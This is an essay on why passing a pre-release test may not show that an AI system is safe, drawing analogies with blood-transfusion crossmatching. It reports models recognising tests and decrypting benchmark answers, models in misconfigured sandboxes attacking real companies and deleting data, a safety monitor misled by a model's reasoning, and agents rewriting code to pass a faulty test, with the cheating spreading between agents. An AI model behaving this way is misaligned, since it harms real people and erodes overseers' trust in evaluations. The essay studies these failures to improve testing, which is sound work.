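Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what its models do. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to link awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

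Awareness of being tested also seems to be greatest where a false pass would be most dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. The 29% and 96% figures come from different tests, so comparing them does not show how fast awareness has grown.

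AISI has urged caution about some of its own reassuring results for this reason, and because its tests cover only some kinds of misbehavior. When it tested whether models would continue an act of sabotage, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and another Claude model, Opus 4.7, never did. Opus 4.7 may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognizing tests.

Sometimes a model uses its awareness of being tested to get a better score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers. Testers often learn of this by reading the model's written reasoning, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning out. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems without writing out any steps, including problems that would take a strong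 competition student about 40 minutes. No model it had tested before could get beyond six-minute problems, 凤凰网科技 reports.

The most promising answer is to test the system on real work. In a silent trial of the discharge-letter assistant, real notes arrive in the usual way, and the assistant has no obvious way to learn that nobody will use its draft. Replaying past chats comes close to this, since GPT-5.2 classed replayed chats as tests no more often than real ones. But a system that sends messages or moves money usually has to be tested in a sandbox, which may contain clues that a capable model will notice.

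### When the label on the test is wrong

If someone puts the wrong name on a tube, the laboratory gets a correct result about the wrong patient. The description of an AI test can also be wrong. People usually worry that a test described as realistic is artificial, but Anthropic had four incidents in 2026 in which tests described as artificial turned out to be real.

In cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner, the models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In seven runs, four Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. One model published malicious software, and another copied a company's user data and deleted records. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products.

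The models had seen plenty of evidence that they were on the real internet, and they tended to explain it away. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, roughly on the grounds that the models had believed what they were told, but it withdrew that diagnosis in September. Its researchers reran the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but went on acting much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

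The other models reasoned differently. Opus 4.7, which had never continued sabotage in AISI's test, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then stopped when it realized its mistake. In most reruns, though, it continued the attack.

The false description also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a program that reviews a model's work afterwards for dangerous behavior. It flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could also read the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

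A crossmatch can't hurt the patient because it takes place in a tube, but a badly isolated AI test can cause the damage it is meant to prevent. The incidents also complicate the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because a model that thinks it is in a test may behave worse than it otherwise would. Anthropic suspects that its models, when unsure, tend to conclude that they are in a test because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Models that often suspect a test during testing may therefore also suspect one fairly often in real use.

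Even an accurate description is not enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate exercise in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated that exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the surroundings as simulated.

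Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of anything this serious. None had included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The audits also had not settled which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. Only one had been trained on tasks that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers this a mistake. As with GPT-4o, people preferred the version that turned out worse, and the test results gave no clear reason to overrule them.

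Anthropic has since built an exercise like the one it had lacked. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of the test. Anthropic also became less confident in its own assessments. In the *System Card* (2026) for its next models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

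Mislabeled environments are still an easier problem to solve than evaluation awareness. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked, and it now runs monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of the paused ones.

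As a simpler check, a hospital testing an appointment-booking agent could have a technician try to reach the live booking system from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. If the technician succeeds, the test must not begin. A replay in which the system only drafts text and has no tools carries little risk of reaching the live system.

### One version at many sites

Most transfusion errors harm one patient, or two when staff swap the patients' units, but a flaw in an AI model can appear everywhere the model runs. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the company released its sycophantic update. OpenAI completed the rollout in two days.

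Shared failures can be much worse than separate ones even if the average number is the same. Suppose that 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given month, so that on average one hospital has a failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals have one in the same month is less than one in 10 million. If they all come from a single fault in the shared model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 hospitals fail together. Hospitals could not then send patients to an unaffected neighboring hospital, and the experts who might fix the problem would be needed everywhere at once.

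Separate compatibility tests offer limited protection against this. Suppose that 200 hospitals use the invented discharge-letter assistant and each tests it on 400 letters. The assistant has a dangerous fault that affects one letter in 1,000. The chance that a given hospital sees the fault at all is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

Two-thirds of the hospitals would see no dangerous drafts during testing. Most of the others would see one and still pass the assistant, because the rule allows up to three failures. If each hospital then discharged 1,000 patients a week, the assistant would produce about 200 dangerous drafts a week in total.

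But shared faults are easier to find if the sites pool their results. The 200 hospitals would test 80,000 letters between them and could expect about 80 examples of the fault, which is enough to recognize a pattern and report it to the vendor. A hospital can't learn as much from another hospital's crossmatch, because the patient and the unit are both different. Pooling works less well for faults that depend on one site's records or instructions, which a local test is best suited to catch.

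Blood banks also share blind spots, such as failing to detect the antibody anti-Wra, but these cause scattered reactions in single patients. In software, a single event such as an update can trigger a shared fault for everyone on the same day.

### Software can be withdrawn

Staff can stop a transfusion, but they can't remove the cells that have already entered the patient. OpenAI could withdraw its update. It finished the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

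A hospital can return to its old way of writing letters at any moment, so it can accept more uncertainty about an AI system than about a unit of blood it is about to give a patient. The harm done by a bad system depends on how long it runs. At 16 dangerous drafts a week, the worst case that the invented hospital accepted, the system would produce about two in one day and 48 in three weeks.

But withdrawing the software does not reverse what it has already done. A discharge letter that omits a blood thinner may already have reached the patient's family doctor. Someone who quit a job on the advice of a sycophantic chatbot does not get the job back when the company restores the chatbot's old version. In the malicious software incident, the public repository removed the package in under an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

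People also have to notice the failure before they can withdraw anything. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained it. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. People noticed the sycophancy within days because huge numbers of them were talking to the model and many complained. But a missing line in a discharge letter might go unnoticed until the patient had a stroke.

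### Which differences weaken the case for a test

Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognize that it is being tested, weakens the comparison most, at least for capable agents that have to be tested in a sandbox. Failing the sandbox test is still a good reason to reject an agent, but passing it is much weaker evidence than a negative crossmatch. For software that turns a finished record into a draft, testing on real cases largely avoids this problem. The comparison is also weaker because no one can list all the ways an AI system might fail. This matters more for general-purpose chatbots, whose users may want things that are bad for them, than for systems whose outputs an expert can check against a source.

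Reversibility also weakens the case for testing before use, because it makes some tests unnecessary. If a site would notice failures quickly and could undo them easily, it may learn more from a small, closely watched release than from a long test beforehand. That doesn't apply to an agent that can delete records or make payments.

Mislabeled environments and correlated failures only require changes to the test's design. Testers should check the sandbox before they trust it, and sites that use the same version should pool their results and avoid all adopting it at the same time.

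## What changes after release that an earlier test cannot show?

An accurate test result can go out of date, which is why blood banks limit the age of a patient's sample. A pass for an AI system can go out of date in four ways: someone changes the system, its inputs change, other AI agents influence it, or its use changes its environment. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, by Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), argues that many of the most consequential behaviors emerge only after release.

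Repeating the test may reveal the change if the tester follows the same procedure with new cases, but rerunning the original cases may miss it. A laboratory that retested a patient's Monday blood sample on Friday would miss an antibody that formed on Wednesday.

| What changes | Would the original cases reveal it? | Would fresh cases reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Yes, if the effect is large enough | Yes, if the effect is large enough |
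| The inputs | No | Yes |
| Behavior, through contact with other agents | No | Only if the cases include the other agents' work |
| The environment, through the system's use | No | Yes, but the result may be hard to interpret |

### The system changes

Most organizations reach a language model through a provider's servers, so the provider can change it without sending them anything. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses that term for undisclosed changes that materially affect the behavior users see. The provider may retrain the model or compress it to save money. It may also change only the software around the model, such as the standing instructions, the safety filters or the rule for choosing which model answers a request.

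Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published which version each general product name currently referred to. None let outsiders confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has moved the name to newer versions several times, so a customer who tested "deepseek-chat" in 2024 tested a different model from the one that now has that name.

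*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of how a model's behavior changes after release. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and talk to another model for 20 turns. In October 2025 they tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name that OpenAI can point to updated versions, and compared the results with an earlier benchmark's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviors such as flattery and encouraging delusions were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. Fourteen conversations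 is a small sample, but GPT-4o's results barely changed between those dates, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test probably doesn't explain the reversal. A site that had rejected the model in August would have had reason to reconsider it.

Small changes are harder to tell from chance, because a model can answer the same question differently twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues measured how often a single version disagreed with itself and got 2.8% and 7.0%. To show that a model has changed, a retest has to find a difference larger than this variation. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change to its infrastructure, but one failure could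 easily be ordinary variation.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change by sending the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words. These probabilities fluctuate around a steady average until something in the model or the servers changes. The team found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes arrived at random at that rate, a service would have about a 42% chance (e^−0.86) of going a year without one. The rate varied greatly by provider, and OpenAI's 19 services showed no changes.

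That figure is weak evidence of how often quality suffers. The method can detect a single step of further training, but it can't distinguish a harmless hardware change from a new model. It also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which 23% of the services on one large gateway did.

Choosing a fixed version reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a fixed version's answers to moral questions in June and August. One component of its bias toward "yes" or "no" halved by August while another was unchanged, so a single overall score could have hidden the shift.

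A provider's fault may also affect only some requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error in August 2025 sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the poorer answers, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If the invented hospital had retested its discharge-letter assistant on 400 letters while the rate was 0.8%, only about three would have gone to the wrong servers.

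Customers also make changes after release. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, adding skill descriptions and general instructions raised the share of tasks that agents completed from 0–8% to 39–63%. Without these additions, many runs ended within three steps, so testing at that stage would reveal little about how an agent behaves when it can do the job. Better performance did not make an agent safer. With the additions, Claude Opus completed the most tasks but had an unsafe action rate of 23%, compared with 7% for the less successful GPT-5.4. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models that followed the rules perfectly in text could turn to high-risk behavior once they had tools, even under the same instructions and policies.

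Rerunning the original cases is the cleanest check for this kind of change because only the system differs. But the cases have to test whatever is new. If the hospital lets its assistant send letters as well as draft them, 400 drafting cases will not show whether it sends them to the right doctor.

### The inputs change

A system that nobody has changed can still get worse because it receives different data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from changes in how software records it. The two can look identical in the data. Their example is a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Suppose the data show customers listening less. They may be losing interest, in which case more of them will cancel and the company may need to retrain its model. Or a fault may have stopped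 the software from matching customers to their listening history, so it fills in zeros. Those customers are no more likely to cancel than before, and the company has to repair the records.

COVID-19 changed both the patients who came to hospitals and the way staff recorded them. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. Another common measure of accuracy rose over the same period, so a hospital that tracked only that measure would have thought its model was improving. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* attributes both changes to a shift in the outcome the model was predicting.

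That paper's own data are about surgery. During the first wave, there were fewer planned operations and the patients were in worse condition, but after the second wave the figures had almost returned to normal. However, anesthesiologists had begun to record patients' physical condition before surgery more often, and they kept doing so.

A modest average drop in a model's performance can hide much larger drops for some groups of patients. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts death in the hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, doctors started ordering fewer of two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). The model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. After the fall in BNP tests, it dropped by 0.26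 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, although estimates for such subgroups are less certain. When two of the other hospitals adopted a more sensitive test for heart damage, the researchers detected no shift in the data. It would have been hard to guess beforehand which change mattered, because adopting a new test sounds like the bigger one.

Sometimes the only thing that changes after release is how hospitals record diagnoses. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tested a model of heart failure and stroke risk that was trained on records up to 2013. Its AUROC declined slowly and then fell rapidly between October and December 2015, when hospitals switched to a new edition of the international disease codes.

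Not every model decays after release. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed predictions of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals and found no significant change in AUROC from year to year, even during the pandemic. The predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium became less accurate, but not enough to make the models less useful for decisions. A software company was testing its own models in this study, so the results call for some caution. The paper also mentions a hospital elsewhere that had to shut down its sepsis tool because alerts more than doubled during the pandemic. A site therefore can't assume either that its model will drift or that it will stay stable.

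Rerunning the old cases would reveal none of this, because the same model would receive the same data and give much the same answers. The site needs new cases with known outcomes. Doctors can check a draft letter within days, but a bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted.

### Contact with other agents changes behavior

Exposure to one another's work can change how AI agents behave, just as a first transfusion can lead a patient to form an antibody. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running the same OpenAI model.

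Each agent received a programming problem and a set of automatic tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents either submitted a correct program that failed the test or reported the problem, while cheating agents made their programs return the wrong answer.

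When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents who saw that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

The record showed agents how to cheat and signaled that cheating was acceptable, and the experiments suggest that both mattered. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Cheating could also start without contact between agents. When agents working alone were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

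Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over three rounds, the overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%. It reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In the smaller teams, warnings worked much less well once the record showed a cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

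These experiments used one kind of programming task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary work. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

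A patient's immune system remembers an antigen for years, whereas Vaid's agents kept the habit of cheating mainly within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem. A site can therefore probably clear the habit by starting new agents, as long as they don't inherit a record or code that still contains the cheat. But cheating spread between agents, whereas one patient's antibodies don't cause another patient to form them.

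Retesting an agent alone would give the same reassuring 7%. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. A site would do this by adding its shared files and messages to the test cases, including some examples of shortcuts that were accepted.

### Using the system changes its environment

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this example of a prediction that influences what it predicts. An ordinary test assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D, meaning the mix of inputs and outcomes that the model will meet. In performative prediction, the mix depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the distribution becomes D(θ), and the model's average error in use, its performative risk, is

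PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ measures how wrong the model is on that case. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases used to judge them. A test before release uses the old D, which the model has not yet influenced.

A small example, adapted from one in the paper, shows how a model can pass on the old data and fail on the new. Suppose that a bank charges everyone the same interest, and that 70% of borrowers in a high-risk group default. (The rate is unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) The bank then starts to set interest by predicted risk. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.2 points to the group's default rate:

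default rate = 70% + 0.2 × (prediction − 50%)

The bank requires predictions to be within 3 points of the true rate.

| Stage | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on old data | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| First version in use | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| After retraining once | 74% | 74.8% | 0.8 points |
| After many rounds of retraining | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

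The model passes a perfectly accurate test, but its predictions become wrong as soon as the bank relies on them. Retraining makes the predictions correct again, but five more borrowers in every hundred now default than before the bank had a model. Choosing a model purely for accuracy could raise defaults further. In the paper's version of the example, which also has a low-risk group, the model with the smallest average squared error would predict an 83% default rate for the high-risk group. This prediction would push the group's actual rate up to about 77%. It would still be too high, but the average error would be smaller because outcomes are easier to predict when more of the group default.

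Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

Predictions can also be self-defeating, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in a review. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to fall, and 50 of them would fall without help. Nurses assist the flagged patients and prevent 30 falls, so only 20 patients fall. The share of correct warnings drops from 50% to 20%, although the model is as good as before and has helped prevent falls, as the hospital wanted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same point about predicting a disease in order to prevent it. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the nurses' help, the model will learn that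 such patients seldom fall. It may then stop flagging them, and more of them will fall without that help.

Fresh cases would show that something had changed in both examples, but accuracy alone would not show whether the change was good. The bank's model became accurate while doing harm, and the hospital's model prevented injuries even though it looked worse. To judge whether a change is good, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the model.

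For simplicity, the theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever it runs. In a real hospital, the seasons, staff and patients change at the same time, so the model's influence is hard to separate from theirs.

The discharge-letter assistant makes no predictions, but using it could still change the notes it receives. The hospital tested it on notes written by doctors who expected to write the letter themselves. Once doctors know the assistant will write the letter, some may write fuller notes to help it, and others may write less because they assume it will fill the gaps.

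### Was the test wrong, or did it become outdated?

A failure that appears after release may have been present during testing but gone undetected. In spring 2026, Anthropic added a line to the instructions for its coding agent, Claude Code, to make it less wordy. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop for two models, which the earlier tests had missed. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after its release.

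A test can also be wrong because it examined the wrong version of a product. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through the connection that software developers use than on the ChatGPT website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. A test through the developers' connection would have misjudged the website on the day of the test, whether or not OpenAI later changed anything. The August result for "gpt-5-chat-latest", by contrast, may have been accurate for the model behind that name in August.

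Vaid's lone agents could be an example of either the wrong test or an outdated one. Testing them separately was wrong if the company already planned to run them in a team, but if it formed the team a year later, the test was right at first and became outdated. With performative prediction, passing the test leads to the change that makes the result outdated.

Blood banks keep a patient's sample after a transfusion so that they can test it again if something goes wrong. An AI site that keeps its test cases and the version it tested can make a similar check:

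- If a more careful test of the original version finds the failure in the original cases, the first test was wrong.
- If the original version passes those cases but the current one fails them, the system has changed.
- If the current version passes the original cases but fails fresh ones, the inputs have changed, possibly because of the system itself.

If the original test was good but has become outdated, it only needs repeating on current cases. If it was insensitive, running it every week would only repeat the same mistake. The invented hospital can easily keep its 400 letters and the reviewers' grades, but if the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, only the vendor can keep the old version available.

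## What must follow the test for its result to stay valid?

If a hospital's AI assistant for writing discharge letters passed its test in January, the hospital needs to know in June whether that result is still valid. Blood banks face the same question with every compatible crossmatch. They set a time limit on samples, watch the patient closely as the transfusion begins, report errors to a national scheme, and keep a lifelong record of each patient's antibodies. A site that uses AI can copy these safeguards, though the evidence for some of them is weaker than their long use suggests.

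### When a pass should expire

A blood sample expires after three days if the patient has recently been pregnant or had a transfusion. AABB's *Judd's Methods in Immunohematology* applies the same limit if nobody knows the patient's history. A site using an AI system should likewise assume that the model has changed if the vendor can't or won't confirm that it hasn't.

These events should void a pass for an AI system:

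| Event | What the retest needs |
|---|---|
| New version or new instructions, or a vendor who can't confirm that nothing has changed | The full test, on fresh cases |
| New tool or permission | Cases that use it, in a sandbox if it could do damage |
| New group of users or patients | A sample from that group |
| New record software, form or coding scheme | Cases recorded in the new way |
| Other AI agents start working on the same files | Cases that include those agents' work |

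Some of these events invalidate only part of the test result. If the hospital extends its assistant to the children's wards, the result for adults still stands. The hospital also needs an easy way to detect unannounced changes. It could rerun a few dozen of the original cases every night and call in the doctors only if the new drafts differ from the original ones by more than the normal variation between runs.

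Rerunning old cases can't show whether the patients or their records have changed, so the hospital also has to repeat the test on new cases from time to time. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that every hospital test a model on its own data before using it and keep repeating the test. They object to treating a model as safe everywhere once it has passed on data from a few outside hospitals, which researchers often pick because the data are available. Many models depend on how a hospital works as well as on its patients' bodies, so Youssef and colleagues would question how a model for predicting readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) similarly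 argue that patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so one good result can't settle how a model will perform elsewhere.

This is a good argument for retesting, but Youssef and colleagues did not compare hospitals that retest with hospitals that don't. I'm also wary of their word "replaced".

Outside tests can rule out a bad model before hundreds of hospitals each pay to discover the same flaw. Fine-tuning the model on data from a silent trial, as proposed, is further training, so it produces a new version that the hospital must test on fresh cases.

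A retest should also keep the original definition of failure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it gave false alarms more often for Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated, meaning that a given score meant the same risk in every group. Both sides used the same data but defined failure differently. If a hospital changes its definition between January and June, it can't tell from the results whether the assistant has changed.

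### How often to repeat the test

Suppose that material changes arrive at random at a rate of λ per month, and that the site tests every T months. The chance that nothing has changed t months after a test is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval from 0 to T gives the share of time for which the last result is still current, and the rest is time spent on an outdated result:

outdated share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

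The table compares two rates of change. The first is an assumed rate of one material change every two months (λ = 0.5), which allows for changes in instructions, tools and patients as well as in the model. The second is the 0.86 suspected changes a year that Chauvin and colleagues found in the average model service.

| Time between tests | Outdated share at 0.5 changes a month | Outdated share at 0.86 changes a year |
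|---|---|---|
| One year | 83% | 33% |
| Three months | 48% | 10% |
| One month | 21% | 3% |
| Half a month | 12% | 2% |

At the higher rate, a site that tests every quarter would spend almost half its time relying on an outdated result. The system might still be safe during that time, since a change may be harmless or even an improvement, but the site wouldn't know whether it was.

Testing twice a month would cut the share to 12%, but the invented hospital's test uses 400 letters, each read by two doctors, so 24 tests a year would require 19,200 readings. Advance notice of changes would reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the hospital hears of four in every five changes beforehand and retests before each one takes effect. Only 0.1 changes a month then come without notice, and quarterly tests leave the hospital with an outdated result at most 14% of the time. This takes about nine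 tests a year instead of 24, which is a strong reason to require advance notice in the vendor's contract.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.5%, it has about a 14% chance of exceeding the three failures the hospital allows in 400 letters, and a 46% chance of doing so at least once in four tests. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand what it will do after a failed retest. It might have doctors write the letters themselves for a week while reviewers examine more drafts, rather than abandon the assistant at once.

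### A small first dose

Doctors sometimes have to transfuse a patient even though every unit of blood looks incompatible. In autoimmune hemolytic anemia, the patient's antibodies attack their own red cells, often by binding to antigens that at least 99% of people have, and they react with nearly all donor cells in the laboratory. These autoantibodies can also hide a dangerous alloantibody, which an estimated 30% to 50% of patients with such autoantibodies have. Distinguishing the two kinds of antibody can take days.

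For these patients, the first part of the transfusion can serve as a test. Binsfeld, Devey and Gothot (2024) report in *Transfusion support and pre-transfusion testing in autoimmune haemolytic anaemia* that an international consensus recommends giving 20 mL from the unit quickly and then observing the patient for 20 minutes. If there is no reaction, the transfusion continues. Staff can also check a blood sample for free hemoglobin, which would show that cells are bursting inside the vessels.

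This "biological crossmatch" is old, and researchers have spent decades looking for something safer. Frias Boligan, Sandhu and Branch (2022), in *Methods to Evaluate the Potential Clinical Significance of Antibodies*, consider it dangerous to give incompatible blood with no idea of what will happen. In the early 1980s, laboratories began to imitate the body's response instead. In the most reliable of their tests, a technician adds antibody-coated red cells to monocytes, white blood cells that swallow coated cells. If 100 monocytes swallow more than five red cells, the antibody is probably harmful. One patient's antibody reacted in the antiglobulin test but scored below five in this test, and the patient then received the supposedly incompatible blood without any problem.

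The evidence that the small dose itself protects patients is weak. *Safety of red blood cell transfusion despite serologic incompatibility* is a study of 93 adults with autoimmune hemolytic anemia in Palermo, Italy, 29 of whom needed transfusions. Of the units with a recorded result, 61% were incompatible, yet the researchers recorded no hemolytic reactions. They think immunosuppressive drugs, which about 90% of the transfused patients received, helped prevent such reactions. The study is too small to show which precaution mattered.

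A short observation also catches only fast reactions. Even the usual check at 15 minutes may come too early for most reactions. *Optimizing Monitoring Frequency During Blood Transfusions* (Mordiffi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which only 15% of reactions had appeared by then. At the authors' hospital in Singapore, 60% of reactions appeared within two hours. Most of the hospital's 72 reactions were mild, so the 15-minute check may still catch some of the worst ones. A severe ABO mismatch can cause symptoms at once, while fevers and rashes take longer. The Singapore data don't establish when serious reactions occur, because there were only 15 and the paper places them mainly in the first hour in one passage and in the third hour or later in another. The hospital proposed seven checks per transfusion, fewer than its previous ten but more than the usual three. None of these schedules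 would catch a delayed reaction.

A site can use staged release, giving the AI system to a small share of users or tasks first, with a rule for stopping. For example, the hospital could start with 100 letters, have a reviewer compare every draft with the record before the doctor signs it, and stop at the third dangerous draft.

| True rate of dangerous drafts | Chance of stopping within 100 letters |
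|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% |
| 2% | 32% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 10% | more than 99% |

The rule would almost certainly stop a disastrous assistant and would rarely stop a good one. But it would usually let through an assistant at the 2% threshold, so it can't replace the earlier test on 400 letters. It mainly limits the damage if the live system is much worse than the test suggested. At a 5% failure rate, the hospital would see three dangerous drafts before stopping, whereas a full launch would produce about 50 in the first week.

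The stopping rule has to be based on a measure of the harm it is meant to catch. In the small trial of its sycophantic update, OpenAI measured ratings and usage, which looked good despite the sycophancy. The first stage must also last long enough for the harm to appear. A reviewer can spot a medicine missing from a draft the same day, but it may take six weeks for anyone to notice that a patient has missed a follow-up appointment. The hospital could detect the problem sooner by checking whether each draft includes the appointment than by waiting to see whether the patient attends.

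### Checking whether the test still predicts anything

A blood bank rarely learns whether a unit it rejected would have been harmless, because nobody transfuses it. Patients with autoimmune hemolytic anemia are an exception, since doctors may give them incompatible units when nothing better is available. The blood bank learns more about the units it passes, because staff watch the patient and can report a reaction. A software team that releases changes based on tests alone may not learn whether even the changes that passed cause problems.

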